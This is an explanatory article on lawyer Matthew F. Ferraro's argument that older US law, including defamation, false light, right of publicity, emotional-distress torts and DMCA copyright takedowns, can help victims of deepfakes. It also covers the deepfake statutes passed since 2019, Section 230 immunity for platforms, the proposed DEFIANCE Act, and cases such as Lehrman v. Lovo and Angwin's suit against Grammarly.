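# Matthew F. Ferraro on how existing law can help victims of deepfakes

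## Ferraro's argument and where it is set out

A deepfake is a photo, video, audio clip or text made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), often to show a person saying or doing things they never said or did. American states began to pass statutes against deepfakes in 2019. Matthew F. Ferraro, an American lawyer and former intelligence officer, has written on the subject since that year. He argues that even without such statutes, victims already have grounds to sue under much older law, such as defamation, privacy, trademark and copyright law.

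Ferraro developed the argument at the law firm WilmerHale, as a senior associate and then as counsel. From 2023 to 2025 Ferraro was senior counselor for cybersecurity and emerging technology to the US Secretary of Homeland Security, and for part of that time also ran the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which advised on AI in critical infrastructure. Crowell & Moring, the law firm where Ferraro is now a partner, gives these dates in its profile *Matthew F. Ferraro*. Ferraro's practice still includes deepfakes, and the American Bar Association's cybersecurity handbook has a new chapter by Ferraro on how lawyers should deal with them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Matthew F. Ferraro Authors Dealing with Deepfakes Chapter in ABA Cybersecurity Handbook* (2026).

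### The writings of 2019

Ferraro's argument began as advice to companies. In February 2019 he and Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, published an article in the *Washington Post* on false stories that damage companies' reputations and sometimes let the people behind them profit illegally. They wrote that to withstand such attacks, "a corporation needs communications and litigation strategies", and that it should rehearse for the attacks as it does for cybersecurity breaches. WilmerHale quotes these lines in its summary of the article.

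A webinar in June of that year, mainly for banks, financial services, healthcare and aerospace businesses, focused more on lawsuits. According to WilmerHale (2019), Ferraro described the threat, and the partner Brent Gurney then went through the claims that a targeted company could bring. Gurney told companies to work out in advance which courts and jurisdictions had the most helpful precedents, because they would have no time to do so during a crisis. His advice implies that whether a company can sue depends on the jurisdiction.

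In September 2019 Ferraro wrote about the new deepfake legislation, first in an article on a Texas statute for the trade publication *Law360* and, two weeks later, in WilmerHale's *Deepfake Legislation*, a survey of every deepfake bill then pending or adopted in the country. Ferraro was therefore already familiar with the new statutes when he wrote, in March 2020, that older law might also help victims.

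### Torts, causes of action and free speech

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. The injured person, not a prosecutor, brings the case, usually pays for it, and has to find out whom to sue. Each cause of action, or legal ground for suing, has elements, which are facts the person suing must prove. Defamation, for example, requires a false statement of fact about someone, communicated to others, that harms that person's reputation. If any element is missing, the claim fails, no matter how cruel the deepfake is.

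Most American tort law is state law, which judges developed case by case and legislatures have amended, so it differs across the country. For instance, only some states recognise the privacy tort of false light, so the same video may support that claim in one state but not in another. The main trademark and copyright statutes are federal. Federal law also overrides some state claims, including most claims against online platforms over what their users post.

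The US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits both bodies of law, because a court that makes someone pay for speech is using government power. An opinion that implies no false fact is not defamation, because nobody can prove it false. The amendment also protects many false statements of fact. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official cannot recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct without proving "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court reasoned that critics would stay silent if they had to guarantee the truth of every detail. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. No majority agreed on the reasoning, but four justices refused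 to treat falsity alone as enough to remove protection. People can still sue for fraud and defamation because these involve some further harm as well as a falsehood.

A deepfake is therefore not unlawful merely because it is fake. Someone who wants to sue over one has to show that it did a kind of harm the law already recognises, and Ferraro's list of claims is in effect a list of those harms. Spivak (2019), in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, turned to the same older claims after concluding that the First Amendment prevented lawmakers from regulating deepfakes, and examined defamation, the privacy torts, the right of publicity and copyright as the remaining remedies. Ferraro has never needed so strong a premise, because the older claims can exist alongside valid new statutes.

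### The paper of March 2020

Ferraro, Chipman and Preston (2020) make the argument most fully in *Identifying the Legal and Business Risks of Disinformation and Deepfakes*, which WilmerHale published on March 12, 2020. They start with disinformation, by which they mean falsehoods spread deliberately to influence how the public sees a person or business, and they say deepfakes make this old problem worse. Stephen Preston chaired the firm's defense and national security practice.

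The first and by far the longest part describes eleven risks: reputational damage, extortion and harassment, social engineering and fraud, credential theft, market manipulation, insurance fraud, labor and employment disputes, problems for the entertainment industry, gaps in cybersecurity insurance, falsified court evidence, and scrutiny by regulators. Real incidents illustrate many of these, but a good number did not involve AI. Under reputational damage, for example, a hoaxer on 4chan used Starbucks' font and logo in 2017 to advertise free drinks for undocumented immigrants. Anti-vaccination activists in 36 states and eight countries posted thousands of false reviews of a Pittsburgh pediatric practice, and Russian operatives posing as New Yorkers claimed to have fallen ill from a small company's turkeys. The authors then ask the reader to imagine the same attacks with convincing video, such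 as footage of a new self-driving car in a fiery crash that never happened. In early 2020, the case for worrying about corporate deepfakes was still largely a forecast based on what cruder fakes had done.

The second part, on causes of action, takes up little more than a page. Its central claim is that state and federal laws "bar many kinds of online hoaxes." The authors concede that free speech rights protect opinion, but say victims may have recourse, particularly where someone defames a private individual or makes money from spreading lies. The First Amendment generally protects defendants less in those two situations, because a private individual usually does not have to prove actual malice to win damages for defamation, and the Constitution does not protect fraud.

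The authors then list the relevant laws, starting with claims for injury to a person or a reputation, including defamation, false light and intentional infliction of emotional distress. They move on to claims for commercial harm, such as interference with prospective business and unfair trade practices, then to the federal trademark and copyright statutes, and finally to two new California laws on deepfakes. They focus throughout on the people who make or spread the material, and say in one sentence that none of these laws affects the immunity of social media platforms.

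Ferraro and colleagues list laws that might apply to deepfakes, but they do not set out the elements of any tort, cite a court decision in this part, or say how a judge would apply a given claim to a synthetic video. The right of publicity, a person's right to control the use of their name, image, voice or likeness, appears on the list twice. The authors write cautiously that laws "could be applicable" or "may" provide remedies, depending on the circumstances. This is unsurprising in a paper that a law firm wrote for businesses, with a notice at the end that it is general information and not advice on particular facts. The list gives a company's lawyers claims to consider, but it does not prove that victims would win.

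The third part gives seven practices for companies, from monitoring social media to registering trademarks. The seventh is "If necessary, go to court." Ferraro was less guarded in a lecture to business students at Notre Dame in February 2021. According to The Observer's *Lecturer explores fake news in business* (2021), he told them that when the facts and the law are on their side they should "go to court, and you will find success."

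### Measures short of a statute

Three weeks after the client paper, Ferraro (2020) published *Through A Straw Darkly*, a short essay about a conference on deepfakes that New York University had held that March. The title comes from a remark by Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who said that focusing on deepfakes alone is "like looking through a straw." Wizner's example was a set of fake fliers about immigrants' rights that looked as though the ACLU had issued them and were handed out in immigrant communities. Such fliers can mislead people about their legal rights without any use of AI.

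Ferraro agreed, and pointed to the false stories about the coronavirus then spreading with the disease. Ferraro thought the most convincing deepfakes of politicians and celebrities were "still largely in the future", while ordinary deception was already reaching almost every part of life. This matters when advising victims because a defamation claim depends on whether a statement is false and harmful, regardless of the tool that produced it. The older law therefore covers both the flier and the deepfake, which a statute written around AI may not.

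Unlike the client paper, the essay also describes a wide range of options between doing nothing and passing a new federal or state law: ethical guidelines, professional rules, administrative regulations, informal policy guidance and social norms. Its example is a set of ethics guidelines in the House of Representatives against spreading deepfakes. Such rules can bind people whom a lawsuit would reach late or never, and adopting them does not require a legislature to define a new crime. Ferraro does not discuss their obvious limit, which is that a House guideline would not restrain an anonymous person outside the House.

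Speakers at the conference raised the harm of the "liar's dividend", the advantage that wrongdoers gain when they can dismiss genuine images as fakes. Mounir Ibrahim, a former American diplomat, recalled that the Syrian authorities had dismissed incriminating pictures in this way. Most of the claims on Ferraro's list do not cover this harm, because there is no forger to sue.

### The first deepfake statutes, and the many since

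When Ferraro and his two co-authors wrote their paper, three states had statutes aimed at deepfakes. The same authors set out the terms of those statutes in a WilmerHale client alert, *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019).

| State | In force or enacted | What the law covers | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | In force July 1, 2019 | Distributing "falsely created" explicit images or videos without consent | Prosecutors: up to a year in jail and a $2,500 fine |
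| Texas | In force September 1, 2019 | Creating a deepfake video and causing its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Prosecutors: up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| California (two laws) | Enacted October 2019 | Nonconsensual deepfake pornography; election deepfakes without a warning label, distributed with actual malice near Election Day | Victims and candidates, who can sue |

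Congress also passed legislation on deepfakes in December 2019, but it gave victims no grounds to sue. It only required intelligence reports on foreign deepfakes and funded a prize of up to $5 million for detection technology.

Only the California laws, then, let an injured person go to court without a prosecutor. In Texas, the mayor of Houston, Sylvester Turner, had to ask the district attorney to investigate an opponent's television advertisement that used edited photos, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes laws and proposals flood US* (2020). Most of WilmerHale's clients had only the older law to rely on. None of the new statutes would have helped a company whose chief executive appeared to insult an ethnic group in a forged recording, an example from the March 2020 paper.

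Speaking to Malwarebytes in January 2020, Ferraro welcomed the states' new statutes as experiments by "laboratories of democracy", but saw a drafting problem. California's election law originated with a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that someone had only slowed down so that she seemed drunk. Ferraro said a law broad enough to cover such "cheapfakes" might also cover the routine editing of any broadcast interview.

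The states still passed new laws, and by July 2026 only one state had no deepfake law, according to Ryan (2026) in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found that most dealt with political or sexually explicit content, the same two subjects as the first statutes. Forty-eight states now have laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, by Ballotpedia's count of August 2026. Thirty-one have laws on election deepfakes, and 28 of those require disclosure, according to a national count reported in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). In many of these states, a fabricated advertisement can keep running as long as it carries a warning. Courts have delayed some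 of the election laws, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. A business harmed by a deepfake outside these two fields still has to rely mainly on older law.

Later scholarship partly supports Ferraro's central claim. In a study for the Mercatus Center, Ball (2024) concluded that distributing malicious deepfakes is often, but not always, already a crime. In *Deepfake Torts*, a fifty-state survey from 2025, Kadri and West found that legislators drafting deepfake laws frequently borrow the framework of tort but change parts of it, including the rules on who may sue, what state of mind the defendant must have had, and what remedies a court can order. Kadri and West take the need for such changes as evidence that tort law deals poorly with anonymous makers, copies that spread faster than any lawsuit, and injuries to the public at large.

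## Claims against the person who made or spread the deepfake

Two examples from the March 2020 paper help show what the claims on Ferraro's list can and cannot do. In the first, which is hypothetical, a forged audio clip makes the high-profile chief executive of a public company seem to disparage an ethnic group. The second is the real case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist. In 2018 a fake sex video that appeared to show her spread online, evidently in reprisal for her critical reporting on Prime Minister Narendra Modi. According to reports that Ferraro and colleagues cite, the abuse that followed gave Ayyub heart palpitations that put her in hospital, and she withdrew from the internet.

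Matching either example to a particular claim requires American case law. An American court might treat Ayyub as a public figure because she is well known, so a similar video of someone with no public role is the simpler comparison.

### Defamation

A person suing for defamation must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to other people, was at fault, and had no legal privilege to make the statement. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the falsity must be material, since courts tolerate some margin of error. The degree of fault required depends on who is suing. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may let a private person win compensation by proving negligence, but public figures and public officials must prove actual malice.

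A forged recording implies that the victim spoke the words, even if it makes no explicit claim about the victim. The Supreme Court considered invented quotations in print in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), in which the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson accused a journalist of making up quotations. The Court held that a made-up quotation can damage a reputation simply because saying such a thing would reveal a bad trait in the speaker. The chief executive's clip is damaging in this way. The Court added that altering someone's words amounts to knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning. A wholly invented slur easily meets that test.

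A high-profile chief executive may well count as a public figure, though courts differ on business leaders. That status matters little in a claim against the forger, who knows the recording is false, but it matters a great deal in claims against the thousands of people who pass it on. Most of them will have believed the clip, and a more realistic forgery makes that defence more plausible.

In *Disinformation Litigation Lessons From Media Co. Losses*, Ferraro, Hogue and Tompros (2023) reviewed the suits that the voting-technology companies Dominion and Smartmatic brought over claims that they rigged the 2020 presidential election. Although none of the suits involved a deepfake, they show how a plaintiff can establish actual malice against people who repeat a falsehood. Several judges let the cases proceed because the companies had alleged specific reasons why the defendants should have doubted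 what they were broadcasting. Some of the accusations had no credible evidence behind them and were so improbable that only a reckless person would have repeated them. The broadcaster Newsmax also kept airing the story after Dominion sent a memorandum refuting it. The judge dismissed Dominion's claim against Fox Broadcasting because Dominion offered no facts about that company's state of mind. Fox News and its parent company settled with Dominion in April 2023 for $787.5 million.

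The chief executive could likewise send proof of the forgery to the broadcasters and large accounts spreading the clip. Anyone who kept presenting it as real after that would be much more exposed to liability. The argument from improbability would help less, because a realistic recording of an executive saying something offensive is not inherently improbable.

A defamation claim fails when a reasonable audience would not take the deepfake as fact. This protects the maker of an obvious parody and usually the maker of a clearly labeled clip. A tiny label that most listeners miss may not protect the maker, and someone who cuts the label off before reposting the clip creates a new falsehood.

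This rule is harsh on victims of sexual deepfakes. A fake video that passes as real implies that the victim took part in filmed sex, which is a false and damaging statement of fact. If the same video is posted on a deepfake website under a title that calls it fake, it does not imply this, so the defamation claim fails even though the victim may be just as humiliated.

### False light

False light is close to defamation but protects a person's feelings and dignity more than their reputation. The victim must usually show that the defendant publicized something that gave a false impression of the victim, that the impression would be highly offensive to a reasonable person, and that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Some states accept negligence when the victim is a private individual.

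"Publicity" means communication to the public at large, or to so many people that the matter is sure to become public. Emailing the clip of the chief executive to two directors is enough for defamation but not for false light. If the forger posts it on social media, both claims are available, but false light adds little because the clip plainly damages reputation. Only the executive can bring the false light claim, since a company has no personal privacy to invade.

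False light is more useful than defamation when a falsehood is offensive but doesn't harm the person's reputation. A realistic fake nude of a private person might not make anyone think worse of her, particularly if it seems to be a stolen private photograph, but it still portrays her in a false and highly offensive way. Clearly labeling the image as fake usually defeats this claim too, because the audience is no longer misled.

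Texas, Florida and Colorado are among the states that reject false light. In *Cain v. Hearst* (1994), the Texas Supreme Court reasoned that the tort largely duplicates defamation but lacks the procedural limits that protect speakers in defamation cases.

### The right of publicity

A right of publicity claim does not require proof of falsehood. According to Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a plaintiff under California law must show that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity and appropriated their name or likeness to the defendant's own advantage, and that the plaintiff did not consent and suffered injury. New York's statute is narrower and covers use "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade".

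The chief executive can easily prove use of identity, lack of consent and injury, but the defendant's advantage is harder to prove. Sheffner (2026) writes in *From Merchandise to Movies* that these laws typically cover commercial uses, such as an advertisement or merchandise, and that extending them to other speech raises serious First Amendment questions. Someone who forges the clip to embarrass a company is not selling anything with the executive's voice. If the forger used the cloned voice to promote an investment scheme, the claim would be strong. A claim over a sexual deepfake posted out of spite has the same weakness as one over the clip, and even a website that earns money from such videos can argue that they are expression, not advertising.

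One of the two entries for this right on Ferraro's list limits it to deepfakes of a public figure, which is narrower than the law in most states. Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, writes that virtually every state gives some protection by statute or judge-made law, and that most of these laws cover ordinary people as well as celebrities.

A 2025 ruling suggests that the old right of publicity can cover synthetic voices when a company sells them. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, an AI voice-over company, alleging that it had sold clones of their voices. People later revealed to be Lovo employees had hired them through the freelance platform Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports that the court let their publicity and contract claims go ahead but dismissed their federal trademark claims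 and most of their copyright claims. The actors still had to prove the claims that survived.

Ferraro and Tompros (2021), in *New York's Right to Publicity and Deepfakes Law Breaks New Ground*, describe a law that extends the right of publicity to protect performers from unauthorised digital replicas for 40 years after their death. A producer who adds a conspicuous disclaimer is not liable for the replica. The law also lets living people sue over sexual deepfakes. They need not show any commercial use, only that the person who shared the material knew or should have known that there was no consent. A disclaimer is no defence in these cases, which makes sense because it keeps viewers from being deceived but does not prevent sexual humiliation.

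### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

To prove intentional infliction of emotional distress, a victim must show that the defendant's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that the defendant intended to cause severe emotional distress or recklessly disregarded the risk of it, and that the victim suffered severe distress as a result. Most claims fail on the first requirement. Insults and ordinary cruelty are not enough, because under the standard formula the conduct must go "beyond all possible bounds of decency".

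A fake sexual video made to punish a private person is a strong candidate for a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Ayyub's case, as the March 2020 paper reports it, the apparent motive of reprisal would support intent, and the hospital visit would support severe distress. Unlike claims under the other torts, a private victim's claim does not automatically fail if the video is labeled as fake, because it rests on outrageous conduct rather than a false statement.

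Public figures do not have that advantage. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the minister Jerry Falwell sued over a parody advertisement that described him having drunken sex with his mother. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that a public figure who claims distress over such a publication must prove, as in libel, a false statement of fact made with actual malice. A chief executive who counts as a public figure therefore cannot use this tort to get around a label or a parody defence. A claim over an unlabelled clip may also fail, since a forger who wants to move the share price may have given little thought to causing distress. The company itself has no such claim because it cannot suffer emotional distress.

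Juries can nevertheless award large sums. Ferraro, Hogue and Tompros discuss Ruby Freeman and Wandrea Moss, Georgia election workers who sued Rudy Giuliani for defamation and emotional distress after he falsely accused them of election fraud. In December 2023, after the article appeared, a jury awarded them about $148 million, including $40 million for emotional distress.

The rapper Megan Thee Stallion, whose legal name is Megan Pete, brought a suit that involved an actual deepfake. According to the ABA Journal, Pete accused the blogger Milagro Cooper of publishing many false posts about her and urging followers to watch a fake sexual video. In December 2025 a federal jury in Florida found Cooper liable for defamation, for emotional distress and under a Florida statute on altered sexual images, and awarded Pete $75,000. The defamation verdict was then dropped because Pete had not given the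 advance notice that Florida requires before a suit against a media defendant, which reduced the award to $59,000. The older distress claim and the claim under the newer statute both succeeded, even though Cooper had only promoted the video, not made it. But Pete had the money to sue, and Cooper was easy to find.

### LeBron James and the "panoply of remedies"

Ferraro and Louis Tompros, a litigator at WilmerHale, begin *Celebrity Disinformation Victims Have Panoply of Remedies* (*Law360*, September 29, 2020) with an example involving the basketball player LeBron James. The political group FreedomWorks had used his photograph and a misleading quotation to try to draw people to a website that spread unsubstantiated fears about voting by mail. James had condemned the closure of polling places as "systemic racism and oppression", but the group made it seem that he was condemning mail-in voting.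 James wrote on Twitter that nobody should be able to use his name to deceive people about the election, but that he was "[n]ot sure what we can do legally".

The paper's title says that victims like James have a panoply of remedies, but the four torts look weaker than that on these facts. Opposing mail-in voting is a lawful opinion that many Americans share, so a court might well find that attributing it to James was not defamatory. James would also have to prove actual malice. False light fits better because it covers offensive misrepresentations that do not harm a person's reputation, but it would also require proof that FreedomWorks knew the impression was false or did not care. A distress claim would be very unlikely to meet the standard for outrageous conduct.

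The right of publicity is the natural claim for a stolen photograph, but FreedomWorks was campaigning, not selling a product, and that can be a serious obstacle. In a later case, a group called Red Senate raised funds using the name and likeness of Senator Rick Scott, who had allegedly assigned his rights to the National Republican Senatorial Committee. Tushnet (2025) reports in *National Republican Senatorial Committee loses ROP/Lanham Act/UCL claims against alleged "Scam PAC"* that the committee sued under California's right of publicity and unfair competition law and federal false advertising law, and lost. If those claims fail against a group that used a senator's name to collect money, James's claim against a group only seeking visitors to a website would be difficult too.

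According to Futurism, James's lawyers have since sent a cease-and-desist letter to the founder of a platform for AI-generated videos, some of which depicted James. Such a letter lets a victim threaten a lawsuit without paying to start one, but it works only if the lawyers can identify the recipient and the recipient has something to lose.

### Makers whom victims cannot find or make pay

Critics of relying on tort law object that even a perfect claim does little to help a victim if the deepfake's maker is anonymous, lives abroad or has no money. Kadri and West raise the anonymity problem in their survey of deepfake torts, and it applies to every claim on Ferraro's list.

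A victim who does not know the maker's name can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena requiring the platform to hand over account details. Because the First Amendment protects anonymous speech, many courts first require the victim to produce some evidence for the claim and to try to notify the anonymous person. If the platform supplies an IP address, the victim may need a second subpoena to the internet provider, which may no longer have the records. A forger who used a false email address and hid their IP address may never be found. These steps cost money before the case against the maker can proceed, and copies of the deepfake may keep spreading in the meantime.

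If the maker is abroad, an American court may lack jurisdiction over them, and a foreign court may refuse to enforce an American judgment. American tort law would have been of little use to Ayyub, who was in India, unless the maker or the conduct had some connection to the United States.

Even a victim who wins in court may be unable to collect if the defendant has little money. Parents of children killed in the Sandy Hook school shooting won nearly $1.5 billion from the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, who had called the shooting a hoax, but Jones filed for bankruptcy. Most people who make deepfakes have far less money than Jones. The lawyers Schafer and Kloeber add that when a company sues over a hoax on social media, a vindictive defendant with no money to lose may leak documents the company has to produce in the case, even if a court has ordered them kept confidential. As an alternative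 to defamation that does not carry the same risks, they suggest a claim for wrongful appropriation of name or likeness, which is closely related to the right of publicity.

Some victims have sued the company whose tool produced the images. Women depicted in sexual deepfakes that users made with xAI's chatbot Grok have brought a proposed class action against xAI in California. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the judge allowed the women to use pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. In September 2026 the judge also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable. The suit avoids the problem of unreachable makers, since xAI is a known company with plenty of money. Whether victims can also sue the sites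 that host a deepfake depends largely on Section 230, the federal provision that protects online services from most liability for users' posts.

### The Grammarly suit and the defence of existing law

Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people underrate existing legal claims. Her example is a suit that the journalist Julia Angwin filed in federal court in New York on March 11, 2026, against Superhuman, the owner of the writing assistant Grammarly.

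In August 2025 Grammarly launched a tool called Expert Review for customers who paid $12 a month. According to Angwin's complaint, the tool displayed the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and put her name beside comments on users' writing, such as advice to sharpen an opening. It did the same with hundreds of other writers, including Stephen King. Angwin says that Grammarly never asked any of them, and that she learned of the tool from another journalist's report. She is suing under the New York and California rights of publicity and for unjust enrichment, on behalf of everyone whose name the tool used without consent. The tool attributed words to people who never wrote them, though it did not forge anyone's video or voice.

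Grammarly withdrew the tool while facing the suit, according to Times Higher Education. The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed the complaint but no ruling.

Angwin argued in the *New York Times* that the episode shows the need for the proposed federal NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right over digital replicas. Rothman finds this "somewhat mystifying", because Angwin's own suit rests on law more than a century old and is strong if her allegations are accurate. Rothman thinks Angwin could have added other claims, including false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, and possibly defamation, false light and emotional distress. She also notes that the NO FAKES Act might not help Angwin, because it covers only a person's voice or visual likeness and Angwin's complaint is about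 her name. As drafted, the bill would also let others control a person's digital replica without adequate proof that the person had knowingly agreed to each use. Rothman would therefore set a high bar for new legislation.

This is close to Ferraro's position in 2020, and Rothman supports it with a fuller account of state law. It addresses the objection that the law has no suitable claim, but not the objection that victims cannot reach the maker, because Grammarly is an easy defendant to reach. It is a California company with an office in New York, it put the names in its own product, and it says it earns $700 million a year. Angwin's case is also plainly commercial, and the right of publicity is strongest in commercial cases. A win for her would do little to help the chief executive with an anonymous enemy, or a private person whose former partner has posted a fake sexual video.

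### The DEFIANCE Act

A proposed federal law, the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits (DEFIANCE) Act, deals with that last case. Since 2022, federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses real intimate images of them without their consent. The bill would extend this right to realistic forgeries. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly shared one, or made one intending to share it, if that person knew of the victim's lack of consent or recklessly disregarded it.

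The bill would remove several obstacles in the older torts. A label would be no defence, victims would not have to prove outrageous conduct or commercial use, and the same rule would apply in every state. Victims could claim a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, without proving the amount of their loss. They would have ten years to sue, and courts could let them use pseudonyms. These terms would make it easier to find a lawyer willing to take the case, but victims would still have to identify the maker and collect the money. The bill would not help the chief executive, because the forged clip is not sexual.

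The Senate passed a first version of the bill in July 2024, but the House did not act on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed the bill again, by unanimous consent, in January 2026, after a public outcry over sexual images that people had made with Grok. The bill will lapse again unless the House passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

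## Platforms, Section 230 and copyright takedowns

Victims often have more to gain from suing the site that hosts a deepfake than from suing the person who made it. The site has a known address and can usually pay a judgment. It can also delete the deepfake, which may matter more to the victim than money. But Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks most such suits.

### How Section 230 protects a host

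The main rule in *47 USCS § 230* forbids courts to treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A defendant who relies on this rule must therefore show that it provides or uses such a service, that someone else provided the information, and that the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher.

Social networks, forums and dating apps provide an interactive computer service, and everyone with an account uses one. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected a woman who had reposted another person's article in online newsgroups. By that reasoning, someone who merely reposts the forged clip of the chief executive is safe from a defamation suit, even if they know it is fake. They are still responsible for anything they add in their own words. Section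 230 does not protect a television station that broadcasts the clip.

A site can lose its Section 230 immunity by helping to make the material it hosts, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing material as a provider of it. In a 2008 case against the housing site Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had helped to develop unlawful content by requiring users to answer discriminatory questions, but was not responsible for what users wrote in an open comment box. The reasoning about the comment box also applies to a site that lets people upload any video they like.

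Defamation requires the defendant to have communicated the false statement, so a defamation suit against a host has to treat it as a publisher, which Section 230 forbids. A claim for emotional distress doesn't require publication, but courts look at what the defendant allegedly did wrong, whatever the claim is called. If the host's only alleged fault was leaving the video up, the claim still treats it as a publisher and also fails. Goodyear (2026), in *Dignity and Deepfakes*, cites rulings that protected Facebook from a defamation claim, the dating app Grindr from a distress claim, and Tumblr from a suit over nude photographs that users had posted.

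A host keeps its Section 230 immunity even after being told that the material is false. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements that listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number and offered T-shirts making light of the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received many abusive calls and complained to America Online. The court still held the company immune, partly because liability on notice would give services a reason to delete whatever anyone complained about.

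Even a victim who wins in court against the poster may be unable to force the site to remove the content. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a defamation judgment over reviews on Yelp, but the California Supreme Court held that Section 230 barred an order requiring Yelp to remove them. Sites may still choose to comply with such judgments.

### Deepfake laws that left the immunity in place

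In March 2020 Ferraro and colleagues wrote that several enacted and proposed deepfake laws "specifically recognize and extend" the platforms' immunity, but they did not name those laws. A state cannot enlarge a federal immunity, but it can exempt platforms from its own statute. Ferraro and Tompros point out that New York's law preserves Section 230 in its provisions on both dead performers and sexual deepfakes. The law therefore gives victims no new claim against a site that refuses to take a deepfake down.

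Deepfake legislation now usually exempts platforms. Washington State's later law against malicious deepfakes exempts online services and telecommunications companies, although in *Washington State Broadly Criminalizes All Malicious Deepfakes, Expanding on Existing Deepfake Regulation*, the law firm BakerHostetler doubts that the law would have reached them without the exemption. The regulatory news service MLex reports similar exemptions in election deepfake bills that legislators introduced in at least 20 states.

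Legislators have a practical reason to leave platforms out of deepfake laws, since Section 230 overrides any state law that conflicts with it. California tried to prohibit large platforms from hosting deceptive AI-generated election content. The satirist Christopher Kohls, the platforms X and Rumble and the humor site Babylon Bee challenged the state's election deepfake laws, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down the hosting ban because of Section 230, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*. He did not need to decide whether the ban also violated the First Amendment.

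### Sending a copyright takedown notice

Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law, sex trafficking law and state laws consistent with it. Goodyear thinks the criminal and sex trafficking exceptions help few adult victims of deepfakes. Copyright, a form of intellectual property, is more useful because it has a procedure for removing material without going to court.

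Ferraro and colleagues write only that the Copyright Act "may provide remedies if the manipulated media is copyrighted." They do not describe the takedown procedure created by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, though their footnote cites a range of sections that includes it.

Only the copyright owner, or someone acting with the owner's authority, may send a takedown notice. The notice must identify the copyrighted work, show where the copy is on the site and give the sender's contact details. The sender must also declare a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use, and confirm under penalty of perjury that they have authority to act. The host must then remove the material "expeditiously", but the statute sets no specific deadline.

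A poster who objects can send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. The host forwards it to the person who requested the takedown and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless that person has gone to court by then. The owner of an American work generally has to register the copyright before suing, and few people register their selfies. But the counter-notice must include the poster's name and address and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, so an anonymous harasser may prefer to leave the deepfake down.

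A copyright owner can also ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena requiring the host to identify the poster. This costs less than a "John Doe" lawsuit, but a judge can refuse to enforce the subpoena in order to protect an anonymous speaker.

A host that ignores a valid notice loses its "safe harbor", the DMCA's protection from damages for users' infringement. The copyright owner can then sue the host for damages, but must still prove that the material infringes copyright and that the host is legally responsible. Goodyear explains that to keep the safe harbor, a host must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts and name an agent to receive notices, but it does not have to search for infringing material itself.

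Hosts tend to delete reported material because leaving it up is risky and deleting it carries almost no risk. A copyright takedown notice may therefore succeed where a lawsuit would not. Bloomberg Law's *With Deepfakes on the Rise, Victims Need a Nimble Legal Strategy* recommends sending one early when a deepfake appears to contain copyrighted work.

### Ownership and fair use

The person who appears in a photograph or film often does not own the copyright, which normally belongs to the photographer or the studio. A woman whose former partner has altered her selfie can send a takedown notice herself. If a friend or a school photographer took the picture, she has to persuade them to send the notice or transfer the copyright to her. A face-swapped sexual video also copies the original pornographic film, and the studio that made that film may have a better claim than the woman whose face was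 added.

The chief executive in the forged audio clip has an even weaker claim. Copyright in a sound recording does not cover a new recording that only imitates the sounds, so a cloned voice speaking new words probably does not infringe the recordings used to train it, even if the company owns all of them.

The Copyright Office's view, quoted by the law firm Keker (2024), is that copyright does not "protect an individual's identity in itself", though Ferraro and colleagues give an actor's likeness as an example of material that may be copyrighted. They also call it an open question who owns the copyright in a deepfake that combines several people's faces and voices. A federal appeals court has since held, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), that a work must have a human author, so a deepfake that a program made on its own may have no owner. The person depicted does not become the owner in either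 case.

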